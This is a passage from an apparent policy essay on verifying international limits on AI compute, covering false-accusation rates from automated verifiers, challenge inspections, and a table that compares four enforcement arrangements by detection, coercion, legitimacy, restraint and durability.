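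The system would also need a way to settle disputed verdicts. Suppose the verifier wrongly reports a violation at 1% of innocent sites. By the estimate cited earlier, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, so a worldwide round of inspections would produce about 3 to 13 false accusations. The accused governments could then admit human inspectors to those sites, and far fewer secrets would leak than if people had inspected every site.

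These tools work better between equals than under a dominant enforcer. Each side must be confident that the verifier has no hidden function like the one in the inspectors' camera system in Iraq. Two countries with similar skills could build the verifier together and search each other's work. A country far behind could not tell whether the enforcer had hidden something in the verifier, and would have good reason to keep it out.

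Compliance tools can't check a building they have no access to, so they would help most with sites that governments declare. Countries of equal power would still have to look for undeclared sites with their own satellites and spies, and then ask to see places the other side had wanted to hide. The MIRI agreement relies on challenge inspections for such access, but a government might refuse one to protect an ordinary military secret.

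### The four arrangements compared

The scores below assume that each arrangement is already working, so they leave out how hard it would be to set up. A dominant enforcer has an advantage in setup because it could begin without its rivals' agreement. The suppliers' club is hypothetical and would use chip sales to enforce the ban, which Pax Silica does not do.

| | Dominant enforcer | Joint US–Chinese policing | Mutual sabotage | Suppliers' club |
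|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Medium: the best tools, but rivals keep inspectors out | High for large declared sites, lower for hidden ones | Medium: spying finds big projects and misses small ones | Medium: can follow new chips, but not those made elsewhere |
| Coercive power | High against small states, low against nuclear powers | High against other states, low against each other | High against any visible bid for dominance, at some risk of war | Medium: can refuse sales, which hurts chip makers like China least |
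| Legitimacy | Low: other states have no say | Medium: the rule binds both enforcers, but other states have little say | Low: no rules and no hearing, though both rivals face the same threat | Medium among members, low in China |
| Restraint of the enforcer | Low: mainly its rivals' nuclear weapons | Medium: each can block the other, but nobody can block both | Medium between the rivals, low towards everyone else | Medium: members need one another's parts and markets |
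| Durability | Low: weakens with the technological lead | Medium: lasts while both fear general agents and still cooperate | Low: fails if either side learns to protect its projects | Medium: lasts until outsiders can make good enough chips |
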